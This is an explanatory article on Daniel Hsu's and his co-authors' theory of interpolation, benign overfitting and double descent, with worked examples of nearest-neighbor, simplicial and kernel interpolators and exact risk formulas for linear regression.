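# Daniel Hsu's theory of interpolation and benign overfitting

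## Why fitting noisy data exactly was expected to fail

A model overfits when it fits the random quirks of its training data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. A perfect fit to noisy data was once considered the clearest sign of overfitting. But researchers have proved, mostly since 2018, that some models can match every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predict new cases about as well as any model could. Daniel Hsu, a computer scientist at Columbia University, developed a good part of this theory, always with co-authors, including Mikhail Belkin, Partha Mitra, Ji Xu and Vidya Muthukumar. He joined Columbia's computer science department in 2013 and is now associate director for research at the university's Data Science Institute (Columbia DSI, 2025).

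### A data set with one wrong label

Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0.5 and 5.5, and the right label is +1 for all of them. Each recorded label is wrong with probability ν = 0.2. This randomness is called label noise, and ν is the flip rate. A sample of five training examples has inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the label at 3 has flipped, so the labels are +1, +1, −1, +1, +1.

The risk of a predictor is its expected error on new examples from the same source. Always answering +1 has a risk of 0.2, because one new label in five is wrong. This is the lowest risk any predictor can achieve, called the Bayes risk. A learning method is consistent if its risk approaches the Bayes risk as n, the number of training examples, grows. It interpolates if it outputs the given label at every training point, which here means answering −1 at input 3.

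The harm from that forced mistake depends on how much of the input range it affects. A predictor that outputs −1 on a fraction f of the inputs has a risk of 0.2 + 0.6f, because it is wrong on those inputs 80% of the time instead of 20%. The nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, outputs −1 from 2.5 to 3.5. That is a fifth of the range, so its risk is 0.32. A predictor that outputs −1 only within 0.01 of the bad example also interpolates the data, and its risk is 0.2024.

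Overparameterized models, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples, can usually interpolate in infinitely many ways. For example, a linear model could fit the five examples using six features. One feature equals 1 for every input, and each of the other five equals 1 at a different training input and 0 everywhere else. If the shared feature has coefficient w, an exact fit requires each other coefficient to equal the corresponding label minus w. Setting w = −1 fits all five labels but gives the wrong answer at every new input. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. In this example, that sum is w² + 4(1 − w)² + (1 + w)², which is smallest at w = 0.5. The model then outputs 0.5 at every new input, which has the correct sign.

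So two models with zero training error have risks of 0.8 and 0.2. The features are contrived, because they let the model fit each wrong label in a separate place where no new input will land. Much of the later theory concerns when ordinary data allow something similar. The minimum-norm choice is less contrived. In linear least-squares problems, gradient descent, the standard method of training by small corrective steps, reaches it when the coefficients start at zero (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021, *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*).

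### The textbook warning and the experiments against it

In the standard textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman warn that a model with zero training error is overfit and "will typically generalize poorly". Hsu opened two talks in 2019 with that sentence in order to argue against it, first *Risk bounds for classification and regression rules that interpolate* and then *Predictive models from interpolation*. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, quote a book in which Györfi and colleagues dismiss a procedure because it may produce a function that "interpolates the data and hence is not a reasonable estimate".

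Warnings against fitting noisy data exactly rest on a real tradeoff. A very restricted set of models may contain nothing close to the truth. As the set grows, the best model in it improves, but a bad model is also more likely to fit the data well and be chosen. On this account, test error falls and then rises, so it makes sense to stop well short of a perfect fit.

Deep learning practitioners had stopped following this advice. In a 2017 tutorial quoted in Belkin's *Fit without fear* (2021), Ruslan Salakhutdinov recommended building a very big system and making sure that "you hit the zero training error".

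Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much neural networks could fit. They replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A small version of the Inception image network, with about 1.65 million parameters, still reached 100% training accuracy, while its test accuracy was 9.78%, or chance level. With the true labels and no explicit regularization, the same network also reached 100% training accuracy and classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. When the team randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training data perfectly. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, reaching the 90% expected from guessing only as the labels became fully random.

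These results left open how close the networks came to the best possible prediction. Belkin, Ma and Mandal came closer to an answer in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018) by studying kernel machines, an older and simpler kind of model. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and each training input. Similarity decays exponentially with distance for the Laplace kernel and with squared distance for the Gaussian kernel. There is one weight per training example, so fitting n labels exactly means solving n linear equations in n unknowns. The solution is a minimum-norm interpolator in the kernel's function space.

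One of their experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with and without 10% added label noise. With 15,000 training examples, the test errors were as follows.

| Method | Fits every label? | No added noise | 10% added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace kernel | yes | 2.39% | 11.41% |
| Gaussian kernel | yes | 2.07% | 12.16% |
| Nearest neighbor | yes | 4.60% | 21.21% |
| Vote of 5 nearest neighbors | no | 4.32% | 13.06% |

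Most of the 11.41% error is unavoidable. Reassigning a tenth of the labels at random among ten digits makes 9% of all labels wrong, because one reassignment in ten lands on the original digit. By the formula that Belkin, Ma and Mandal give for this kind of noise, a classifier with a 2.39% error on clean labels should err on about 11.15% of noisy ones. Training on corrupted labels and fitting every one of them therefore raised the Laplace kernel's error by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. It raised the Gaussian kernel's error by about 1.3 points and the nearest-neighbor rule's by about 8. The Laplace kernel even beat the five-neighbor vote, the classical remedy for noise, which does not fit the training labels exactly.

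Nobody knows the true Bayes risk for real images, so the team also built artificial data in 50 dimensions with two overlapping classes and a Bayes risk of about 15.9%. Interpolating kernel machines stayed within 5% of the optimum on this data, even with extra label noise.

This does not mean that interpolation is necessary. Belkin notes that in some models, fitting the data a little less closely provably gives better predictions than fitting it exactly, and that practitioners often stop training a network early. Interpolation is also not universal in modern AI. Developers often pretrain large language models in one or a few passes over the text, without driving the training error near zero, so Dar and colleagues do not count such pretraining as a standard case of interpolation.

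### Why the usual proofs give no guarantee

Most classical guarantees, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, lay out, control the generalization gap, the difference between a model's risk and its error on the training data. The proofs show that, with high probability, this gap is small for every function in a given class at once. The resulting bound typically has the form

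risk ≤ training error + (a constant) × √(capacity / n).

Capacity measures how flexibly the class can fit data. One common version, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the class can fit any labels on all n training points, its VC dimension is at least n, and the bound allows a risk as high as 100%. Another version, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can match labels drawn by coin toss. Zhang and colleagues had in effect tested this and found that the networks could match random labels perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is near its maximum of 1.

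Belkin has an argument that applies to any measure of capacity, including smaller ones that count only the functions a training procedure would plausibly choose. With two classes and labels flipped at rate ν, no predictor has a risk below ν, and guessing has a risk of 1/2. An interpolating model has no training error, so the gap between its training error and its risk equals its risk. The capacity term, which bounds this gap, must therefore be at least ν to be correct and less than 1/2 to be informative. At ν = 0.4, it has to fall between 0.4 and 0.5, which differ by a factor of only 1.25. Typical bounds contain logarithms and loose constants that overshoot by many times that factor. The capacity term would also have to change with the noise level, and it is hard to see how the usual measures could do so.

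Norm-based bounds, which use the size of the fitted function instead of a parameter count, also fail to explain how a function that fits noisy data can predict well. Belkin, Ma and Mandal proved that for Gaussian kernels and noisy labels, any function that fits the training data by a small margin has a norm of at least A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the dimension of the input space, and A and B are positive constants. Most available bounds grow as a power of the norm, so they increase without limit as n grows. In one artificial data set with two well-separated classes, adding 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at 1%, the Bayes risk.

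Stability bounds depend on how much a training procedure's output can change when one training example changes. For an interpolating method, the worst-case change in a prediction is as large as possible. Correcting the flipped label at input 3 in the small data set, for example, forces the prediction there to switch from −1 to +1. Uniform stability, the strictest version, also does not depend on the labels, as Zhang and colleagues observe, so it cannot distinguish a network trained on true labels from one trained on random ones.

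Margin theory looked more promising because large margins can give useful bounds even for very rich classes of functions. A point's margin is, roughly, how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary between classes. Researchers developed the theory in the 1990s to explain why boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, kept improving after it had fitted its training data. But label noise mixes points from the two classes and leaves no useful margin. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra add that the theory does not cover regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

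In 2018 the three still called it open for debate whether some capacity bound could work. A later result makes that look unlikely, at least for linear models. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) covers a broad family of bounds for the minimum-norm interpolator in linear regression. It proves that any bound in the family that holds for a wide enough range of data sources must be too large by a fixed amount for some ordinary source. The result applies to one method of proof and leaves room for arguments that compute the risk directly from how a particular learning method makes its predictions.

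### The conversations of 2017 and a conjecture

The search for such arguments began in the spring of 2017, during a program on the foundations of machine learning at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) dates the emergence of the puzzle to that program. Hsu recalls on his Columbia University research page that he and Belkin started talking there about a theory of generalization for neural networks and kernel machines, because no theory seemed to explain what people were observing. Hsu and Mitra, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, are thanked in the paper on the 2018 kernel experiments. Later that year Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that certain rules that average over nearby points can interpolate noisy data and still be consistent. By the end of 2018 Hsu and Belkin had turned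 to double descent, the fall in risk that can follow its peak as a model gains parameters.

Hsu and his co-authors had analyzed interpolating methods that work by local averaging in high dimensions. On the same page, which lists work up to 2019, Hsu writes that they suspect deep networks and kernel machines succeed for similar reasons.

A nearest-neighbor method predicts from the labels of the training points around the new point. A network or kernel machine is fitted by an optimization over all the data together, and that procedure is not defined in terms of neighborhoods, so a theorem about nearest-neighbor methods does not carry over to it.

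Many researchers say that training picks the simplest of the interpolating models, and they usually measure simplicity by how small the norm is. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good prediction the way the classical theorems did for the simplicity of a class of models. Zhang and colleagues had already reported that preprocessing the MNIST images with wavelets raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

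### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Bartlett and colleagues introduced the term "benign overfitting" in 2019 for linear regression in which the minimum-norm interpolator fits all the label noise and still predicts almost optimally. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) added the term "tempered overfitting" in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, which sorts overfitting into those three types by how the expected risk behaves as the sample size n goes to infinity.

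Overfitting is benign if the risk approaches the Bayes risk, which means the interpolating method is consistent. It is catastrophic if, even when the noise is small, the risk goes to infinity in regression or to the error rate of random guessing in classification. Overfitting is tempered in the cases between these, where the excess over the Bayes risk stays above zero but is smaller when the noise is smaller.

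The nearest-neighbor rule is the standard tempered case. In the example with flipped labels, its risk approaches 2ν(1 − ν) as the number of examples grows, because it errs when exactly one of the copied label and the new label is flipped. At ν = 0.2 the risk is 0.32, which exceeds the Bayes risk by 0.12. At ν = 0.05 the excess is 0.045. Fitting every point with a polynomial that has as many coefficients as there are points is catastrophic.

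The experiments of 2016 to 2018 showed that interpolating models could predict well, which is a weaker finding than benign overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks to fit noisy labels exactly on increasingly large training sets. The test error leveled off above the optimum, at a higher level when there was more noise, which makes these networks "tempered" in their classification.

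## Predicting from nearby points while fitting every label

In 2018, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra avoided the problem with general-purpose bounds by studying two interpolating rules simple enough that they could calculate the risk directly. Both rules predict from training points near the new input. Simplicial interpolation always has some excess error, but the excess shrinks as the input dimension rises. The weighted nearest-neighbor rule is consistent in every dimension.

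### Interpolating between the corners of a simplex

Simplicial interpolation joins the training points into simplices, which are line segments in one dimension, triangles in two, tetrahedra in three, and shapes with d + 1 corners in d dimensions. Inside a simplex, the prediction is a weighted average of the labels at the corners. A corner's weight rises steadily from 0 on the opposite face to 1 at the corner, so the prediction at each training point equals its label.

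On the five-example data set, the rule draws straight lines between neighboring labels. The line from +1 at input 2 to −1 at input 3 crosses zero at 2.5, so the rule outputs −1 from 2.5 to 3.5, just as the nearest-neighbor rule does. In higher dimensions, it does better than the nearest-neighbor rule. If one corner of a simplex has a wrong label, the rule outputs that label only where the corner's weight exceeds 1/2. This region is a half-size copy of the simplex, with 1/2^d of its volume. The nearest-neighbor rule outputs the wrong label on about 1/d of the volume. In ten dimensions, the two fractions are about 0.1% and 10%.

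A simplex with many corners will usually have several wrong labels, so this picture is too optimistic. The theorems of Belkin, Hsu and Mitra allow for that. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a region with flat faces and that the average label changes smoothly across it. As n grows, the simplices shrink until the labels at their corners differ only in noise. At a random point in a simplex, the squares of the d + 1 weights add up to 2/(d + 2) on average. The excess squared error therefore approaches at most 2/(d + 2) times the variance of the noise, roughly twice the excess error from averaging the same labels equally.

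Suppose 10% of labels, coded as 0 and 1, are flipped, so the noise variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In 98 dimensions, the limit on the excess squared error is 2/100 × 0.09 = 0.0018, while copying the nearest label would give an excess error of 0.09.

The standard conversion from squared error to classification risk is loose, and in this example it allows excess risk of up to 8.5 percentage points. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved a much tighter bound for cases where the label probabilities stay bounded away from 1/2 everywhere, as they do with a fixed flip rate of 10%. The excess risk is then at most the Bayes risk times a factor that shrinks exponentially with d.

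These results describe the limit of large n at a fixed d, which no practical sample can approach in 98 dimensions. Cutting each side of a 98-dimensional cube in half produces 2^98 cells, so placing one training point in each would take about 3 × 10^29 examples. The rule is also not consistent, because it averages only d + 1 labels however large the sample is.

### Weights that become infinite at a training point

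Ordinary nearest-neighbor averaging gives equal weight to the k nearest labels and removes noise if k grows with the sample. The weighted interpolating nearest-neighbor rule also averages the k nearest labels, but changes their weights so that it fits every training label. Each neighbor's label gets weight t^(−δ), where δ is a positive constant and t is the neighbor's distance from the new input divided by the distance from that input to the (k + 1)th nearest training point. A neighbor at the edge of the group has a weight of about 1. As the new input approaches a training point, that point's t falls to 0 and its weight goes to infinity while the other weights stay finite, so the average approaches that point's label.

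The region where one point dominates can be tiny. Take d = 10, δ = 2 and k = 21, with one wrong label among the 21 neighbors. A randomly placed neighbor weighs d/(d − δ) = 1.25 on average, so the 20 correct neighbors together weigh about 25. The wrong one outweighs them only if its weight exceeds 25, which requires t to be below 0.2. In ten dimensions, a ball with a fifth of the radius has 0.2^10 of the volume, or about one ten-millionth.

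The noise left after averaging depends on the squares of the weights. The average squared weight is d/(d − 2δ), which is finite only if δ is below d/2, hence the condition on δ. When it holds, the remaining noise is at most about d/((d − 2δ)k) times the noise variance. In the example, d/(d − 2δ) is 1.67, so the infinite weights leave at most two thirds more noise than equal weights would, and the noise still disappears as k grows.

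A larger k also adds error, because it brings in neighbors from farther away, where the right answer may differ. Suppose the average label changes by at most a constant times r^α over a distance r, where α measures smoothness. The kth neighbor lies at a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d), so the squared error from using distant neighbors is about (k/n)^(2α/d). The error from noise is about 1/k. The two are equal when k = n^(2α/(2α+d)), and the total then shrinks at the rate n^(−2α/(2α+d)). No method, interpolating or not, can guarantee a faster rate for all functions with that smoothness.

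The rate is still slow in high dimensions. In *Fitting Elephants*, Mitra (2021) calculates that with α = 1 and ten dimensions, reducing the error to about 10% takes around a million examples. He suggests that local averaging could explain the success of deep networks only if real data, such as natural images, vary in about ten independent ways, far fewer than the number of pixels in an image.

Donald Shepard had already used infinite weights in 1968 to fill in surfaces between measured points, without any statistical guarantee. In 1998 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak studied a version they named the Hilbert kernel, which weights every training point by its distance to the power −d. They proved it consistent on noisy data but gave no convergence rate. The first draft by Belkin, Hsu and Mitra had a rate, though not the best possible one. In *Does data interpolation contradict statistical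 optimality?* (2018), Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov then reached the optimal rate with a similar rule that averages over all points within a fixed radius, again with an exponent below d/2. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra say that result prompted them to tighten their own analysis. *Consistent Interpolating Ensembles via the Manifold-Hilbert Kernel* (2022) later extended the 1998 consistency result to curved spaces and showed that, on the sphere, the method amounts to a weighted vote of infinitely many random partitions.

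### What happens without a cutoff

The Hilbert kernel uses an exponent of exactly d, while the 2018 rules need one below d/2. In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) study how this choice affects overfitting when every training point contributes to the prediction. They weight each point by its distance to the power −δ and find that overfitting is benign only when δ = d, tempered when δ > d, and catastrophic when δ < d. They call overfitting catastrophic if, for some data source, the error stays above a fixed level however small the noise is. This is a looser standard than requiring the error to be as bad as guessing.

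The reason is how quickly the weights shrink with distance. The ith nearest point is at a distance roughly proportional to i^(1/d), so its weight is proportional to i^(−δ/d). If δ is above d, these weights have a finite sum even for infinitely many points. A fixed number of nearest neighbors then determines each prediction, and more data never averages away their noise. If δ is below d, the distant points dominate the sum because there are so many of them. At δ = d, the sum grows only as fast as log n, and the nearest √n points hold about half the total weight. There are enough of these points to cancel the noise, and they get closer as the sample grows.

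Barzilai and colleagues show how distant points can cause errors by placing a small ball of −1 examples inside a large ring of +1 examples. If δ is below d and the ball is small enough, the ring's points outweigh the ball's own, and the rule misclassifies the whole ball. In a one-dimensional simulation with 2,000 points, 10% of the data belonged to a separate −1 region. For exponents below 1, the error quickly rose to 10% at every noise level, while for exponents above 1, it rose gradually and by less when there was less noise.

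The rules of 2018 avoid this failure because of their cutoff. An exponent below d/2 spreads the weight widely, which does serious harm when the entire data set is included but helps once the cutoff leaves only the k nearest points. Any positive exponent below d/2 gives the optimal rate with the cutoff, but only one exact value works without it, and finding that value requires knowing the dimension of the data. In a second simulation, the points lay on the surface of a sphere in three-dimensional space, and the best exponent was 2, the dimension of the surface. Barzilai and colleagues conclude that anyone unsure of the dimension should overestimate it, since this leads to tempered overfitting, the milder error.

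### Whether the rules explain kernel machines

Few practitioners use either of the 2018 rules, but Hsu and his co-authors hoped the rules would help explain kernel machines and neural networks. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra had one piece of evidence that they might. In one dimension, as the Laplace kernel becomes very wide, its minimum-norm interpolator approaches straight lines between neighboring points, which is simplicial interpolation. Averaging infinitely many random decision trees of a certain kind gives the same lines.

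The resemblance has limits in higher dimensions. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study interpolators with a small Sobolev norm, which measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order s. The Laplace kernel machine minimizes a norm of this type. They prove that if d is fixed and the labels are noisy, any interpolator whose norm is within a constant factor of the minimum has an excess error above some positive constant, however large n becomes. For the usual norm based on squares, the theorem requires s between d/2 and 3d/4, which includes the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions from three upward. Rakhlin and Zhai had already proved that case in 2019 for the exact minimum-norm interpolator.

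In the proof, neighboring training points are about n^(−1/d) apart. One way to fit them all is to place a separate smooth bump on each, so the norm of that function is an upper bound on the minimum norm. Around most noisy points, a function within this bound needs at least roughly the distance between neighbors to return from the wrong label to the right answer. Each of these points therefore causes errors over a region with a volume of about 1/n. Since the number of noisy points is proportional to n, together they cause errors over a fraction of the space that does not shrink as n grows. The weighted rule avoids this because its spikes become much narrower than the gaps between points.

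So the weighted rule is a poor model of an ordinary kernel machine in a fixed dimension. Simplicial interpolation is a better one, because it also has an excess error that more data cannot remove, and that error shrinks as d rises. The near-optimal kernel results described earlier came from data with 50 or more dimensions, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The Gaussian kernel is too smooth for the theorem to apply, but Barzilai and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro that, with enough noise, it does no better in a fixed dimension than a constant prediction, whatever its width. Karhadkar and colleagues note an exception, in which Haas and colleagues (2023) made kernel interpolation consistent in a fixed dimension by adding a narrow spike to a smooth kernel.

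### Wrong answers close to every input

Narrow spikes barely affect the average error, but anyone who looks for them can still find them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proposed that interpolating noisy labels is one way such examples arise.

Their theorem covers any consistent interpolating classifier for two classes, where inputs can fall anywhere in a bounded region and every input has some chance of a wrong label. An input counts as misclassified if the classifier and the best possible classifier give it different labels. For any distance ε and any probability below 1, if the sample is large enough, then with at least that probability every input lies within 2ε of a misclassified one. The misclassified inputs therefore become dense as the sample grows, even though consistency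 means that their total probability goes to zero.

The proof starts by covering the region with a finite number of balls of radius ε. Given enough data, every ball will contain a training example with a wrong label, and an interpolating classifier must repeat that label. This would explain why random changes to an image seldom make a network misclassify it, while a deliberate search for such a change usually succeeds. Devroye and colleagues had found a related oddity in the Hilbert kernel. At any fixed input, its prediction never settles as the sample grows, even if the true function is constant, because a noisy point occasionally lands close enough to disturb it.

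The theorem is a weak explanation of real adversarial examples. It does not explain why they would occur where the labels are clean. It is also asymptotic, and the sample it needs grows exponentially with d. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and divide a unit cube into cells with sides of 0.1. In two dimensions, about 9,200 examples are enough to put a mislabeled one in every cell with 99% probability. In ten dimensions, it takes about 2.8 trillion. Finally, the proof identifies misclassified inputs only at the training points, so it does not establish how large the surrounding misclassified regions are.

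*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies regression when an adversary may move each new input by up to a distance r before the model predicts. The risk is the expected squared error after the worst such move. Any method that fits the labels exactly has an extra risk equal to the average of the largest squared noise among the training points within r of the input. The adversary can move the input onto the noisiest of those points, where the model must output the noisy label, so no change of network architecture can avoid the extra risk.

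The extra risk from fitting every label depends on nr^d, roughly the number of training points within distance r of a given point. While that number is close to zero, the extra risk is proportional to it. Once r reaches about n^(−1/d), the typical gap between training points, the risk stops shrinking as n grows. If r is somewhat larger, the risk grows without limit, and the model does worse than one that always predicts zero. Allowing errors of up to a fixed multiple of the noise level on the training labels does not help. The extra risk goes away only if the allowed error grows like the square root of log n.

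More data can therefore make an interpolating model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". At a fixed r, a larger sample puts more noisy points within the adversary's reach, and the largest noise among them is likely to be greater. They saw this in simulations with one input variable and r = 0.1. As the sample grew from 80 to 300, the adversarial error of a standard smoothing method fell from 0.191 to 0.121. The error of an interpolating method with infinite weights, which has the optimal rate when there is no adversary, rose from 1.233 to 2.246.

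Another of their simulations compares the methods with and without an adversary, using 80 training examples and a different true function. The figures are median squared errors over 100 runs.

| Method | Fits every label? | No adversary | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial smoothing | no | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial with infinite weights | yes | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbor | yes | 0.534 | 0.959 |
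| Minimum-norm two-layer network | yes | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Without an adversary, fitting every label with infinite weights increases the error only slightly. If an adversary can shift inputs by 0.05, on a range from −2 to 2, this method's error becomes about nine times as large, while the smoother's roughly doubles.

These simulations have one input variable, so the training points are close together. The threshold n^(−1/d) grows with the dimension d, which makes it far less alarming in high dimensions. For 10,000 examples in a unit cube, it is 0.0001 in one dimension but about 0.4 in ten. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values each, and with 50,000 images the threshold is 0.996, almost the full range of a pixel. Constants aside, the theorem can explain invisible changes to images only if images vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions.

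An experiment on real data gave a similar result. Peng and Yang trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from 300 examples. With only weight and horsepower as predictors, the network fitted the training data much more closely after 1,000 passes through the data than after 30. Its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its adversarial error at r = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042, though the 3.042 figure has a standard error of about 1.2. With all seven predictors, longer training raised the adversarial error less relative to the ordinary error.

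## Why error peaks and then falls as features are added

Unlike the neighbor-averaging rules, kernel machines and neural networks add up many features of the input, each multiplied by a coefficient. Hsu's work on such models began with a pattern in their test error, which falls as a model gains features, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

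### The curve and its earlier sightings

One of their experiments used 10,000 MNIST digits and random Fourier features, which are waves of random frequency and direction across the input space. Training adjusted only the waves' coefficients and chose the minimum-norm interpolator when many exact fits existed. As features were added, test error first followed the textbook U-shaped curve, then peaked at 10,000 features, one per training example, where the model had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U, and the kernel machine, which corresponds to infinitely many features, did best.

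The error of a two-layer neural network trained on 4,000 digits peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, because the network had to fit ten outputs for each example. By the same calculation, fitting the million images and thousand classes of ImageNet would take about a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks of the time were smaller, so the team expected the classical U-shaped curve to describe them better. Random-feature models also showed the peak on photographs, speech and text. The evidence from random forests is weaker, because the horizontal axis changes partway from the size of a single tree to the number of trees averaged.

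The team attributed the second fall in error to a smaller coefficient norm. Adding features allows more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them cannot increase. When they fitted ten points on a line, the norm was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 was visibly smoother. But their supporting theorem covered only noiseless data and did not predict the height of the peak.

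Belkin and his co-authors suggested that earlier researchers had overlooked the pattern because they worked with small fixed sets of features or regularized their models. In reply, *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) listed earlier reports of it. Vallet and colleagues had found the peak in 1989 on artificial data, by varying the number of examples instead of the number of features. Opper and colleagues proved a first theoretical result in 1990, and in 2000 Robert Duin published curves on real data that closely resemble those in Belkin's 2018 paper. All of this earlier work concerned linear models, and Loog and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with going significantly further.

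### An exact formula for the risk

In *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2020, first posted in 2019), Belkin, Hsu and Xu calculated the whole curve for a simple linear model. Each input has D independent standard normal features. The label is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its true coefficient, plus noise of variance σ². The model uses only p of the features. It minimizes squared training error and takes the minimum-norm solution if several are equally good.

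Call the sum of squared true coefficients the signal, and split it into the part that belongs to the features in the model ("used") and the part that belongs to the others ("omitted"). For p ≤ n − 2, Leo Breiman and David Freedman had shown in 1983 that

risk = (omitted + σ²) × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)).

Belkin, Hsu and Xu proved that for p ≥ n + 2,

risk = used × (1 − n/p) + (omitted + σ²) × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

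Between these ranges, the expected risk is infinite.

Omitted features act as noise because they are independent of the features in the model, and their signal adds to the noise variance σ².

The term with 1 − n/p is the signal lost by projection. When p exceeds n, the training inputs span only n of the p dimensions. The minimum-norm interpolator has no component outside that span, since such a component would increase the norm without changing the fit. Projecting the true coefficients onto a random n-dimensional span preserves, on average, a fraction n/p of their squared length and removes the remaining 1 − n/p.

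The error peaks because the model magnifies noise in the labels. To fit the noise in one label without disturbing the other fits, the model must use the part of that training input that is perpendicular to all the others. The squared length of this part is distributed like the sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables. When p = n, the sum has only one variable, which can easily be close to zero. The matrix the model has to invert is then nearly singular, and the model needs very large coefficients to make even a small correction. The average of one over the squared length is 1/(p − n − 1), or infinity when p is n or n + 1, and adding this up over n examples gives the term n/(p − n − 1). The average can be infinite even though each data set gives a finite error, because a few data sets give extremely large errors.

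The paper's example has D = 100 features, n = 40 examples, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. The model uses a random selection of these features. The formula gives the following risks.

| Features used (p) | Signal lost by projection | Omitted signal plus noise | Magnified noise | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 0 | 0.66 | 25.08 | 25.7 |
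| 39 to 41 | | | | infinite |
| 42 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 24.80 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

This curve has no first descent, because up to the peak each added feature increases error by amplifying noise more than it reduces error by contributing signal. Using all the features is best whenever the ratio of signal variance to noise variance exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is 1.69 here, and the actual ratio is 25. Even so, the overfitting is far from benign. The final risk of 0.67 is about 17 times the Bayes risk of 0.04, and almost all of the excess comes from signal the model fails to recover.

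The case for using every feature also depends on not knowing which ones matter. If the squared coefficients are proportional to 1/j² and the model adds features in order of usefulness, the first 14 features carry 96% of the signal, and the risk is lowest at p = 14, at about 0.12. After the peak, the risk falls to a second low of about 0.44 near p = 53, then climbs to 0.67 at p = 100, where the order no longer matters. Belkin, Hsu and Xu associate this case with scientific work, in which researchers select variables because they understand the subject. Speech and image recognition, by contrast, rely on large numbers of individually weak features.

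In their second model, the true function is a sum of D waves on a circle, and the fit uses p randomly chosen waves to match n of the function's values. The labels have no noise, so the omitted waves alone cause the peak in error. In the limit of large D, with n equal to a quarter of D and a signal of 1, the risk is 2.19 when p is 12.5% above n and 0.75 when the fit uses every wave.

In a follow-up paper, Xu and Hsu (2019) studied principal component regression, which uses the directions in which the inputs vary most. Their analysis allows features to have very unequal variances, but it holds only in the limit of many examples and features.

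### Strong directions for the signal and weak ones for the noise

Unequal variances can make overfitting benign. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives the condition for the minimum-norm interpolator in terms of how variance is spread over the directions of the input space. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, describe a simple case. A few strong directions, far fewer than n, carry the signal, and m weak directions each have variance v. Overfitting is then benign if

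v × m ≪ n ≪ m,

where ≪ means "is much smaller than".

When m is much larger than n, the weak parts of the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, and each has a squared length of about v × m. The model can therefore fit each label's noise almost separately, much as it did in the six-feature example, where every training input had its own feature. A new input is almost perpendicular to all of these weak parts, so the fitted noise barely affects the model's prediction for it.

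In one case, there are n = 1,000 examples, ten strong directions with variance 1, and m = 1,000,000 weak directions with variance v = 0.00001, so v × m = 10. The signal stays at 1 and the noise variance at 0.04. The minimum-norm rule multiplies the strong coefficients by about n/(n + v × m), which shrinks them by 1% and adds about 0.0001 to the risk. Noise in the ten strong coefficients adds 10/1,000 × 0.04 = 0.0004, and noise stored in the weak directions adds n/m × 0.04 = 0.00004. The total risk is about 0.0405, within 2% of the Bayes risk of 0.04, although the model fits every noisy label exactly.

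Too much total variance in the weak directions ruins this. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) study one strong direction with 100 times the variance of each of 50,000 weak ones, so the total weak variance, v × m, is 500 times the strong variance. With 500 examples, the interpolator recovers only half of the strong coefficient. Its squared error is about 0.25, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The best linear combination of the training inputs achieves the same error with about 15 examples, by overshooting the training labels. The model has no label noise, so the interpolator's disadvantage comes entirely from fitting the labels exactly. The training inputs are idealized so that their weak parts are exactly perpendicular, but Ranade and Sahai report the same effect for ordinary Gaussian data in a companion paper.

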